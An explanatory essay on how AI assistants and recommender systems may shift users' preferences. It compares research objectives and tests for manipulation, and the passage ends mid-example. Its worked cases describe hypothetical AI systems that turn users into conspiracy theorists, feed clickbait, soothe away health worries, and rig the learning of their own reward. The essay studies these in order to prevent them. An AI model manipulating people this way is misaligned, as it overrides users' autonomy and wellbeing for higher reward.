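Evaluating each step by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant can prevent the lock-in that initial reward causes. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gets his assistant, but would return to his original self by the next step if left alone. The first step is then evaluated by his conspiracy-theorist preferences and every later step by his original ones. The assistant's best policy is to show him conspiracy theories once and then stop, whereas under initial reward it would keep showing them forever.

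The clickbait example shows how this objective can fail. If the user starts out trusting and doing nothing means showing her news, she would have stayed trusting had the feed done nothing. The feed therefore scores every day by her trusting preferences. By those preferences, clickbait is worth 8 and news only 5, so the feed shows clickbait every day. She is disillusioned from the second day onwards, but this never affects the score, so the feed has no incentive to cause her disillusionment or to avoid it.

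The objective fails in Derek's case too. Without the assistant, he would have kept his ambition to be a poet, so the assistant scores every step by that ambition and pushes him into a life he hates. The objective also doesn't reward improvements that a person wouldn't have made alone. If Charlie would have taken another year to question his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own, his therapy chatbot has no incentive to help him do so now.

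### Penalising shifts in a simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a training method that uses natural shifts. It works as follows:

1. Collect records of what a platform showed its users and what they chose.
2. Train a neural network to predict each user's next preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes a rule for how people choose, and checks whether the predicted preferences would lead to the choices the user made.
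3. Use the network to simulate how users would change with a new recommender, and with one that shows items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender at all.
4. Train the new recommender on the sum of three scores for each item a user picks. These are its value by her preferences at the time, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had with the random recommender.

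In the terms used so far, the method adds real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets about how to value a change in preferences.

They tested the method on simulated users, because only then could they compare the network's estimates with the true preferences. Each user's preferences were an angle on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. They also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, following a model from economics. The table gives the average scores over a simulated run for recommenders trained directly on these users:

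| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards one region of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, what they chose there had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, users stayed closer to their initial and natural preferences, and engagement was about 30 per cent lower than without it. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper calls this loss slight, but it may matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

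The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the same three quantities. Users' preferences also moved less with that recommender, which is better evidence. It is also unclear how well the method would work when developers know people only through a learned model. When the researchers trained and evaluated recommenders with such a model, the penalised one still scored higher. But the model's estimate of the unpenalised one's combined score was 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36.

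A large enough gain from influence can also outweigh a penalty of this kind. Suppose the converted Bob values conspiracy theories at +300 per step instead of +100. Over six steps, converting him scores −100 + 5 × 300 = 1,400 by his current preferences and −600 by each of the other two measures, a total of 200. Leaving him alone scores 60 on each measure, a total of 180. The assistant therefore converts him. A designer who wants to prevent this has to guess in advance how much the converted Bob will value conspiracy theories.

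### Cutting the path through preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive completely. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Few developers would want to specify which beliefs an assistant should encourage, so the aim is for the assistant to gain nothing by changing them.

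Their method uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from an assistant's action to the things it affects, and from those to its reward. In a diagram of Alice's video feed, one arrow runs from what the feed shows to her interests, and another from her interests to her clicks, which are the reward. The feed can get more clicks by changing her interests only because this path exists. Such a path can give the assistant what researchers call an instrumental control incentive over her interests.

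A path-specific objective ignores any reward that arrives by this path. Let a be the action that the assistant is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate part of the world. The score for a is

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

which is the expected total reward if the assistant does a but Z develops as it would have done after ā. This is close to natural-shifts reward, but developers can choose which parts of a person's mind to treat as delicate. For example, they could let an assistant gain by improving Alice's knowledge of train times but not by changing her politics.

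A system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. In the earlier example, a feed can't predict whether Alice will want cooking or politics on a given day, and it could double its clicks by making her want politics every day. Under a path-specific objective, it scores each video as if her interests were still evenly split, so changing them doesn't raise its score. But if a click on a politics video brings in slightly more advertising money, 1.1 instead of 1, politics scores 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 and cooking scores 0.5. The feed then shows politics every day, and Alice ends up wanting only politics.

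The feed would have made the same choices if Alice's interests had been impossible to change. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar test for an instrumental control incentive: whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose its effect on one thing independently of its other effects. The paper also proves that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally, in a technical sense, only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. By this standard, Alice's conversion is an unintended side effect. By Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, the objective still creates an influence incentive, because every optimal policy changes what she wants.

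Farquhar and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, even if deliberate ones could. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think for themselves when they face influences from many directions. That seems less likely for someone who gets most of her news through a single assistant. Developers can show that something is unstable by finding an ordinary behaviour that harms it, but proving stability remains an open problem. Carroll and colleagues note that even the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' paper does not appear to be stable.

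The score is also hard to calculate because it depends on what Alice would click after watching one series of videos if her interests had developed as though she had watched another. No experiment can put her in that position. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so developers have to rely on a causal model of how people change.

### Forbidding influence

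If side effects are the problem, developers could prohibit them as well. Constrained real-time reward maximises

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ),

but only among policies under which the person's preference states develop exactly as they would under inaction, with the same probability for every sequence. The assistant then can't gain by moving Bob into a state that gives higher scores, because every policy that moves him is ruled out. It also leaves Derek alone and shows news to the clickbait user.

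The constraint works well when nothing the assistant does affects preferences. In the exercise example, Alice's preference state depends only on the calendar, so every policy satisfies the constraint. The assistant can then maximise real-time reward, in which the session is worth +2, and make sure she goes.

However, this objective is far too strict for most real assistants. A preference state includes beliefs and moods, so telling Alice that her train is late could break the rule. Diana's trainer could never nudge her to exercise, and a tutor could never make a subject more interesting. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective. Developers could allow small departures from the baseline, but they would then have to measure the size of each departure and decide, for example, whether a new hobby is a bigger change than a new political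 opinion.

The constraint can even favour strange interference. Suppose an assistant saves Alice an hour a day by doing her paperwork, and she would use the time to take up painting and come to love it. Without the assistant, she would never have started. To satisfy the constraint, the assistant must either leave the paperwork to her or make sure she doesn't spend the hour painting.

### Learning that the assistant can't rig

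An assistant that is still learning what someone wants can also make its task easier by influencing her answers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong and others call a learning process riggable if the assistant can push it towards a reward function that it prefers. For example, it might ask Alice a leading question because it finds one of the possible answers easier to act on. An unriggable process prevents this. In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the assistant does not control, so learning is much like ordinary updating on evidence.

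Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still allow some manipulation. Suppose Alice is equally likely to end up wanting a holiday by the sea or in the mountains, and will want whichever one a magazine recommends. The assistant can give her a magazine that picks at random or one that features whichever destination has cheap flights that week. The assistant doesn't know in advance which destination will have cheap flights, so both magazines leave her with a 50 per cent chance of wanting the sea.

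The assistant can't make either preference more likely on average. But suppose the holiday is worth 10 if she wants the destination with cheap flights and 4 if she doesn't. The random magazine then gives an average of 7 and the other magazine gives 10, so the assistant gains by making her taste depend on which flights are cheap. This may be good for holidays, but it would be more troubling to make her political opinions depend on what a publisher wanted to sell.

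The assistance game avoids this because θ is set at random before play begins and the assistant can't change it. If an assistant knows that soothing Alice will make her say yes regardless of what she wants, it learns nothing about θ from her yes. But her answers can count as evidence only if they are about some fixed fact, so when her preferences really do change, developers have to specify which fact they mean. If they mean what she wanted at the start, the objective becomes initial reward, with its risk of lock-in. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* is about protecting the learning process, but an assistant that has learned Alice's reward function honestly could still change her while maximising it.

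### One privileged preference state

Developers could instead decide that one preference state, θ*, is the right one, and score every step by it:

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*).

Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. They count methods that try to correct for a person's biases as examples, such as Evans and colleagues' program for inferring preferences from behaviour. A more ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Nobody can reach that state, so we can't ask anyone what they would want in it. It is easier to learn what people want in ordinary states, but choosing between those states is still just as hard, as the identical numbers for Bob and Diana show.

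Derek's case shows that privileging a preference state in the objective doesn't preserve that state in the person. If the developers privilege his ambitious self, which scores each step as a poet at +10, the assistant makes him a poet who hates poetry, as it would under initial reward. The assistant is then carrying out the wishes of a self that no longer exists.

Arguably, the example leaves out part of what ambitious people want, since many would like to be poets only if they didn't come to hate it. In a DR-MDP, a reward function scores actions and states of the world but not changes in θ, so a person can't state this condition directly. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting people evaluate changes in their own preferences. If Derek's ambitious self scored each step spent hating poetry at −20, the assistant would leave him alone. Such evaluations would help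 people who know which changes they would regret, but not the Derek of the original example, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy.

### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shifts reward, path-specific objectives and constrained real-time reward all compare the assistant with some default, and their advice can depend on which default the developers choose. For the clickbait feed, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as doing nothing, because a site that ranks items by users' votes would probably show news anyway. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If the platform had always shown clickbait, one could equally call that the default. For a user who starts out trusting, the best policies are then as follows, leaving aside the last day, whose effects come too late to count:

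| What counts as doing nothing | Natural-shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward |
|---|---|---|
| Showing news | Clickbait every day | News every day |
| Showing clickbait | Clickbait on the first day, then news | Clickbait every day |

With clickbait as the default, she would have been disillusioned from the second day. Natural-shifts reward then scores most days by her disillusioned preferences, which favour news. The constrained objective requires her to become disillusioned when she would have under the default, so the feed has to keep showing clickbait.

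A random recommender is not a neutral default either. Carroll and colleagues used one in 2022 as a stand-in for an untestable ideal, in which a user sees all the available content and has full control over how her preferences develop. In their simulation, users with the random recommender also drifted, towards the region opposite the one the other recommenders pushed them to. On a real platform, random items would also reflect whatever people upload most.

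The problem is worse for an assistant that someone uses every day. After a year, "what Alice would want without the assistant" could mean what she would want if it stopped working today, if she had never had it, or if she had used a competitor's instead. If it stopped today, she might miss it, so the inaction policy would itself change her mood. Over the month of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants became sadder about losing their AI. If Alice had never had the assistant, she might have asked her friends for advice, but many of them may now be using assistants too.

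A randomised trial could estimate how people change on average without an assistant, but the objectives require probabilities for how Alice in particular would change. After she has used the assistant daily for a year, there is no record of how she would have changed without it.

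## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

People go to tutors and therapists partly to change. A student may hope that a teacher will make a dull subject interesting, and a therapist who never changed a client's attitudes would be of little use. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them. Their example is a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, which is meant to change what the student believes and would be useless if it didn't.

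### One structure, two stories

In one example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, a trainer can nudge Diana off the couch. Both examples have the same rewards and transitions. If chance decided at the start whether an assistant met Bob or Diana, an objective that depends only on rewards and transitions would treat them alike, even if the assistant ought to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general objective can settle which influence is legitimate.

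Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on the model leaving out relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is good for Diana. But they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant, and someone would still have to decide which facts make influence acceptable. A designer can do this by hand for two simple cases, but it is much harder for a social media feed, which may affect a person's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

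### Three cases and eight tests

Three cases will help in comparing the tests that people have proposed:

- Sam hires an AI tutor to get him through a maths exam. The tutor picks puzzles that he can almost solve, and by the summer he loves maths and wants to study it at university.
- Alice's assistant soothes away her health worries, and she now eats badly and is content.
- Alice asks her assistant to make her more patient. It has her practise waiting for small rewards, and over some months her β rises from 1/2 to 0.9.

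The last case simply assumes that such training works. Many people would probably welcome what happened to Sam, object to the soothing, and hesitate about the patience training. The tests give these answers:

| What counts against the influence | Sam's tutor | Soothing | Patience training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system gains by changing the person | Yes, if his progress earns reward | Yes | Yes, if her kept plans earn reward |
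| The system intends the change | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| The person is unaware of it | Partly | Yes | No |
| It harms the person | No | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges |
| The person cannot steer or stop it | No | Yes | No |
| The person did not agree beforehand | Partly | Yes | No |
| The person rejects it afterwards | No | No | No |
| The person did not want to have the new preference | Unclear | Yes | No |

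### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Manipulation has no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that existing definitions draw on four ideas: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Such an incentive doesn't always lead to manipulation. A tutor that earns reward for Sam's progress has an incentive to help him enjoy exercises, because he then does more of them. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages. Developers still have good reason to look for incentives, which probably explain much of the manipulation that systems learn, but finding one doesn't show whether a system is teaching someone or soothing them.

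Intent is meant to distinguish a system that changes people by accident from one that does so systematically. Under Hal Ashton's definition, which draws on criminal law, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Sam's tutor meets all these conditions if it keeps track of his interest and picks puzzles to increase it. Alice's assistant may not meet them, because it may have learned only that reassuring sentences score well, without predicting anything about her worries. The test would then count against the tutor but not the assistant.

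Other definitions could reverse this conclusion. Zachary Kenton and others define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If training on people who dislike being soothed would have produced a more candid assistant, Alice's assistant arguably has something like intent.

The choice of definition has legal consequences. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, link intent to the prohibition on techniques that a system uses "purposefully". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intention can be attributed to an AI based on the aims of its designers, its users or the product itself, or on its foreseeable effects, much as in negligence. Foreseeable effects seem the most useful basis in Alice's case, because developers who reward an assistant for her satisfaction can foresee that it might soothe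 her, whatever happens inside the model.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. That leaves manipulation as the influence she doesn't know about. Covertness fits the three cases better than incentive or intent does, but it is unclear how much she has to know to not be manipulated. Sam knows that he has a tutor, but perhaps not that it chooses puzzles to make him fond of maths. Even a system's designers may not fully understand what it does.

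People can also be partly aware that they are being manipulated. In preliminary interviews for Smith and colleagues' experiment on hidden objectives, one person who had talked to a manipulative chatbot described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

Open influence can be objectionable too. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman give the example of guilt trips, which may hide nothing. Smith and colleagues cite earlier findings that disclosure can backfire, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. Influence can also be objectionable when everything the system says is true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone could keep you off a plane by telling you about real crashes. Alice's assistant could soothe her with true stories about people who lived on burgers until they were ninety.

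Most people ultimately care about harm, but measuring it requires a welfare standard. By one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Alice would have said when she first asked for help that the soothing harmed her, but she would disagree once she was contented.

Facts about her health can help settle this. If her worries were accurate, she is now more likely to become ill, which counts as harm on most views of welfare. If she was healthy but lay awake over every headache, a good doctor would also have reassured her. Kenton and others include such considerations in their definition of manipulation, which refers to faulty mental states and to influence that bypasses deliberation. They acknowledge that the definition might also cover a harmless story that plays on the emotions. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body raise a similar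 problem, since they may persuade people without telling them anything new.

### How a change comes about

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann focuses on the process by which values change, and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Sam to exam technique because he had once said he hated maths would not be manipulating him, but it could violate the second requirement by depriving him of something he would have come to value.

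Legitimacy here depends on how a person's preferences change, much as an election can be fair whoever wins. A person can come to love jazz by listening to it with curiosity or by joining a cult that worships it, and the difference in legitimacy does not depend on whether jazz is worth loving. Ammann tentatively suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines it herself and the more she can slow, stop or redirect it.

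Sam could have dropped the tutor in any week. Alice could also have switched off her assistant, but it was removing the worries that would have led her to do so. A formal right to stop gives people little protection if the influence changes whether they want to stop.

The freedom to stop at any time also has a disadvantage for someone with present bias. If each patience exercise is tedious now and benefits her later, Alice may skip it for the same reason she skips the gym. She might reasonably want an arrangement that is hard to leave for a month. Under Ammann's suggestion, the difficulty of leaving would count against the training, even though Alice chose it freely.

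### Consent in advance

Consent is a familiar way to make influence acceptable. Alice asked for the patience training but never agreed to the soothing. Sam's case is less clear, because he agreed to exam preparation but not to a new passion. He could have agreed to that too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that someone could meaningfully ask a recommender system to influence them to learn more mathematics.

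But people can't always know what they are agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has it and it changes what she cares about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. She can't properly imagine it beforehand and can judge it only by her old values, but afterwards she judges it by values the experience gave her. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul concluded in 2014 that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. If that is right, Sam could not have given properly informed consent to loving maths, since he didn't know what loving it would be like.

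Pettigrew replies that a person whose preferences may change can still choose rationally by averaging the preferences of the selves she might become, weighting each self as she thinks right, but Paul is not convinced.

On Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, people can acquire values rationally, but they do it gradually and not in a single decision. For example, someone may suspect that there is something in jazz that she can't yet hear, and keep listening for that reason. An assistant that followed this account would ask for consent repeatedly, in small steps. After a month of puzzles, Sam knows a little of what it is like to enjoy maths and can decide whether he wants more.

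A person can also consent to a process without knowing its result. Someone who enters therapy can't know who she will be in a year, but she can know that the therapist will explain the methods, tell her the truth and let her leave. She may still dislike the result. Alice couldn't give this kind of consent because her assistant never explained what it was doing.

### Endorsement afterwards

Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own later judgment. This test avoids the difficulty of consenting to something unknown, and Sam's tutor passes it easily.

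Alice's assistant also passes the test, because she is content. But influence can change the standards by which a person judges it. Bob, for example, would probably thank the assistant that converted him. The more completely a system changes those standards, the more reliably it passes.

All values have causes. Parents and schools shape the standards by which children later approve of their upbringing, and if that made their approval worthless, hardly anyone's approval would count. This is a fair reason not to dismiss later endorsement altogether, but it leaves open which causes should make us suspicious.

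A more practical reply is to check whether the endorsement survives. The assistant's developers could tell Alice what the soothing was for, give her accurate information about her diet, and ask her again after some months without the assistant. Sam would probably still love maths after learning how his tutor chose the puzzles, but Alice might be furious to learn the purpose of the soothing. A thorough enough conversion could survive all these checks, so passing them is good evidence of legitimacy but not proof.

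Pettigrew replied in 2022 by requiring the person's approval both before and after the influence. The soothing fails this test, because the Alice who asked for help would have been horrified. Sam's tutor might fail it too, if Sam thought beforehand that loving maths was a waste of time. Pettigrew softens the requirement so that only a person's global utilities have to favour the nudge. Local utilities are what she values at a given moment, while global utilities also give some weight to what she values at other times.

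To see how this works, suppose that people give a weight of 0.7 to their present values and 0.3 to their later ones. Sam rates an hour of maths at −1 beforehand and at +4 afterwards. His global evaluation beforehand is

0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = +0.5,

so he approves. Alice rates her new diet at −10 beforehand and +10 afterwards, which gives −7 + 3 = −4, so she doesn't. But if the soothing were so effective that she later rated the diet at +30, her earlier self's global evaluation would be −7 + 9 = +2. Strong enough influence can therefore pass the test in both directions, unless a person may give no weight to values she thinks a system has manufactured.

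Carroll and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of utility can be cleanly separated. When Bob says how bad it would be to see conspiracy theories, he may already have accounted for the fact that he would become a happy conspiracy theorist. Averaging in his later happiness would then count it twice.

### Preferences about one's own preferences

Alice has wishes about what to want as well as about what to eat. A smoker who craves cigarettes may wish that he didn't, and philosophers and economists call that wish a meta-preference. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answers into account. Meta could also ask them later whether they approve of how they have changed.

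This test rightly counts the soothing as manipulation, because Alice wanted to go on caring about her health, even on days when she was tempted not to, and her assistant changed that. But it supports the patience training. It gives no clear answer for Sam, because he had probably never considered whether he wanted to love maths. Most of the preferences that a feed or chatbot changes may be like this, since few people have a settled view about, for example, whether they want to become keener on sailing.

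Following someone's meta-preferences can also be wrong, as when a man might want an assistant to rid him of his guilt about how he treats his wife. Platforms also lose money if users who wish they were less attached succeed in leaving. Meta-preferences can change like any other preferences. After enough soothing, Alice may no longer wish she cared about her health, so the assistant would need a record of what she wished before it began soothing her.

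### Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one formal proposal. It starts from the view that AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it.

Their model resembles a DR-MDP, but the main differences are that it separates beliefs from preferences and divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The assistant tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole course of events, but only among policies that meet certain constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, although designers set them and they may not match what a particular person wishes to want.

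The table gives the four constraints that they state formally and shows how Alice's assistant could meet each of them while soothing her:

| Constraint | What it requires | How soothing could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference, added up over time, stays below a limit | Once she stops caring about her health, her values no longer conflict with her appetite |
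| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she has little dissatisfaction with what happened | She is content |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to those under a baseline policy | The limits are generous |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences do not grow on average | She still knows the risks but minds them less |

A further principle, empowerment under uncertainty, is that the less sure an assistant is of what someone wants, the more it should preserve their ability to shape their own future. For Alice, that might mean at least keeping her medical check-ups in the diary. The principle has no formula yet.

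Kanwal and Tran want coherence to come from adjusting practical goals to deeper commitments. But one measure of conflict they suggest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is symmetric. It falls by the same amount whether Alice's appetite moves towards her values or her values move towards her appetite.

The reflective endorsement constraint can be written as

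D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened up to the final time T, D is the person's dissatisfaction with it as judged from her final preference state θ_T, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction allowed. Final reward also judges everything from the last preference state, and the constraint inherits part of its flaw. If the assistant converts Bob before time T, the conspiracy theorist he has become does the judging, and he has no complaints.

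The constraint can still give an assistant a reason to influence someone, though a weaker one than final reward does, because the assistant gains nothing from more endorsement than it needs. Suppose the assistant's estimate of Alice's well-being is highest when she orders takeaways every night, but she would regret this at the end, which breaks the constraint. The assistant can then either give up the takeaways or soothe Alice so that she doesn't regret them, and soothing her lets it keep the higher estimate.

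Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of T and mention judging over a period instead of at a single moment. This would help Derek, whose assistant could otherwise push him through years of poetry he hates and stop just before the final judgement. It wouldn't help Bob if he stayed converted for the whole period.

The main protection against conversions must therefore come from bounded influence. This constraint limits the distance between the average preference state under the assistant's policy and the average under the baseline, both at any one time and summed over all times. The baseline need not be inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be a human tutor, so Sam's AI tutor would use none of its allowance if a human tutor would have made him equally keen on maths.

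The sum penalizes lasting changes more than brief ones. With a limit of 30, a shift of 0.5 that lasts 100 days adds up to 50 and exceeds the limit, while a shift of 4 that lasts a week adds up to 28 and stays within it. This suits a worry about permanent conversion, but it also penalizes good education, whose effects are meant to last.

Because the constraint compares averages, it can miss large changes in a person's preferences. Suppose her politics would otherwise stay at 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, but an assistant moves her to either −1 or +1 with equal probability. The average is still 0, so the constraint detects no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition counts this as influence because it compares the probabilities of every sequence of preference states.

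Designers could repair some of these details, and Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a starting point. They leave the limits, the baseline and the measures of distance open, and say that each choice involves a value judgement. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or violence, because leaving that person alone may not be good for them.

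### Making someone more patient

An assistant can correct for present bias without changing the person who has it. It can discount what Alice says on Thursday, or arrange a penalty for skipping the gym. Patience training changes Alice herself. With a β of 0.9, a session is worth

−6 + 0.9 × 8 = +1.2

to her on the day, compared with −2 before. She now goes willingly, whereas with a penalty she would go but still wish she could stay at home.

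If present bias is an error, the training looks like a correction. Alice dislikes effort and values her health as much as before, and only the extra weight she gives the present has shrunk. But in a DR-MDP, β is part of her preference state, because it affects how she evaluates outcomes. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether removing a bias counts as a real change of preference.

The soothing leads Alice to approve of her diet by a standard she didn't have before, whereas the training in patience leads her to approve of exercise much as she already did every Wednesday, when the session was still a day away. The training can't have manufactured that endorsement, because she held it beforehand. Patience isn't entirely new to her either, since she is already patient about anything far enough in the future.

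Her consent is also unusually secure, because she would agree to start the training the next day, whichever day the assistant asked.

But the training that gets Alice to the gym by raising her β also affects her other choices. In the earlier example of the school play, which has the same numbers as the gym session, she planned to work overtime but went to the play. With a β of 0.9, working is worth +1.2 to her when the evening comes, so she stays at the office and misses the play.

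The training does seem to change who Alice is in this respect. Her family may have known her as someone who drops everything for them at the last minute, and she may like that about herself. Yet she would have agreed to the training beforehand, because she always plans to work when she decides ahead of time, and she would endorse it afterwards. She would have objected only while leaving the office, and the training removes the preference behind that objection.

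The assistant could try to train her to be more patient only about exercise, which would change her less. Before any training, it could also ask her on the evening of a play why she went, and then show her the answer when she decides whether to begin.

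## What a guarantee of benefit can promise

Whether an assistant should make Alice more patient depends on which of her evaluations its developers trust. The original guarantee for assistance games assumed that she had only one, so this question did not arise. The same argument works for someone with several conflicting evaluations, but it proves a benefit according to only one evaluation at a time.

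An invented example combines present bias with influence. Alice planned to exercise this evening, and her assistant has three options:

- N: It does nothing, and she skips the session.
- C: It holds her to her plan, and she goes.
- S: It soothes her until she stops caring about her health, and she skips the session.

| Who scores the options | N | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run self | 0 | +2 | −1 |
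| Tempted self | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Soothed self | 0 | −6 | +3 |

The scores for C follow from the earlier exercise example, in which the effort counts as −6 and the later health benefit as 8. The tempted Alice halves the benefit, and the soothed Alice gives it no weight, so she counts only the effort. Under S, the long-run Alice expects later harm worth −1 from no longer looking after herself, and the tempted Alice halves that too. The soothed Alice enjoys a free evening without guilt.

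Developers could offer Alice four kinds of guarantee:

| Guarantee | Promise | Standard of comparison | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to one self | She does at least as well as with no assistant | The scores of one chosen self | C, N or S, depending on the self |
| Benefit to every self | No self does worse on average than with no assistant | The scores of every self she could become | N |
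| Limits on influence | Her preferences develop as they would have anyway, or nearly so | Her preferences under a baseline policy | C |
| Duties of conduct | The assistant is loyal and careful, or does what its role requires | Legal, professional or agreed standards | Usually not S |

### Benefit to one chosen self

Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π when the preference state θ scores every step:

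EU_θ(π) = E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)].

Suppose developers choose one of Alice's preference states, θ*, and the assistant follows the policy that ranks highest under θ*. That policy ranks at least as high as inaction under θ*, because inaction was one of the candidates. The proof doesn't assume that Alice's preferences are fixed, so the guarantee holds even if they are time-inconsistent or the assistant influences them. However, it only guarantees benefit according to her preferences in θ*.

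If the assistant maximises initial reward and its developers adopt the long-run standard, it picks C. Alice gains 2 by her long-run preferences, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that she benefits by the preferences she has when she must put her shoes on. The same guarantee held for Derek's ambitious self when the assistant made him a poet, even though he came to hate poetry.

The proof also assumes that the assistant knows what the chosen self wants, but an assistant that learns from behaviour may not. The woman who books sessions only because she enjoys signing up behaves just like Alice, but going is worth −1 to her by the long-run standard, so holding her to the booking would harm the self the guarantee is supposed to protect.

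Final reward also has a guarantee, and it leads the assistant to choose S. If the assistant chooses N or C, Alice ends the evening unsoothed and rates it at 2 at most. If it chooses S, she rates the evening at 3. The developers could truthfully tell customers that people who use the assistant end up more satisfied than they would have been without it. But this claim compares a soothed Alice's rating of one evening with an unsoothed Alice's rating of another, and the two ratings have no common scale.

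### Benefit by every self's judgement

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter guarantee that doesn't require developers to choose a self. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

where Θ contains every preference state the person could reach under at least one of the assistant's policies. Each state scores the whole course of events, including the steps when she is in some other state. If she has only one preference state, this is the original guarantee of benefit.

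The idea of unambiguous desirability comes from game theory, where a deal satisfies a participation constraint if no party would do better by staying out of it. Here the parties are the selves a person could become. The idea also builds on Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires a person to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends that test to policies with many steps and many possible selves.

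A guarantee of benefit has an advantage over averaging the selves' scores. It compares each self's score for a policy only with her own score for inaction, so developers needn't decide whose scale is right. For example, on the day before the session, Alice halves the value of everything that lies ahead, so she scores C at +1 and S at −0.5. These are half the long-run self's scores, but both selves accept C and reject S.

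Inaction always passes, since every self rates it exactly as highly as itself. Any other policy has to satisfy all the selves at once, and a single objection is enough to rule it out. Bob's case shows how little this can leave. Suppose an assistant acts for n steps and shows him conspiracy theories on k of them, on average. His original self scores this at

10(n − k) − 100k = 10n − 110k,

compared with 10n for inaction. He therefore rejects every policy in which k is above zero, even if the chance of seeing a single conspiracy theory is tiny. The conspiracy theorist he might become would welcome any of these policies, but his approval can't outweigh the objection. Diana has the same numbers, so her trainer may never nudge her off the couch.

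Passing the test isn't enough to make a policy a good choice, because inaction passes even when every self would like something better. Carroll and colleagues therefore add Pareto efficiency. A policy π satisfies their full criterion, ParetoUD, if it is unambiguously desirable and there is no other unambiguously desirable policy π′ such that

EU_θ(π′) ≥ EU_θ(π) for every θ in Θ,

with a strict inequality for at least one θ. In other words, no other policy that passes the test would make some self better off without making another worse off.

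Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

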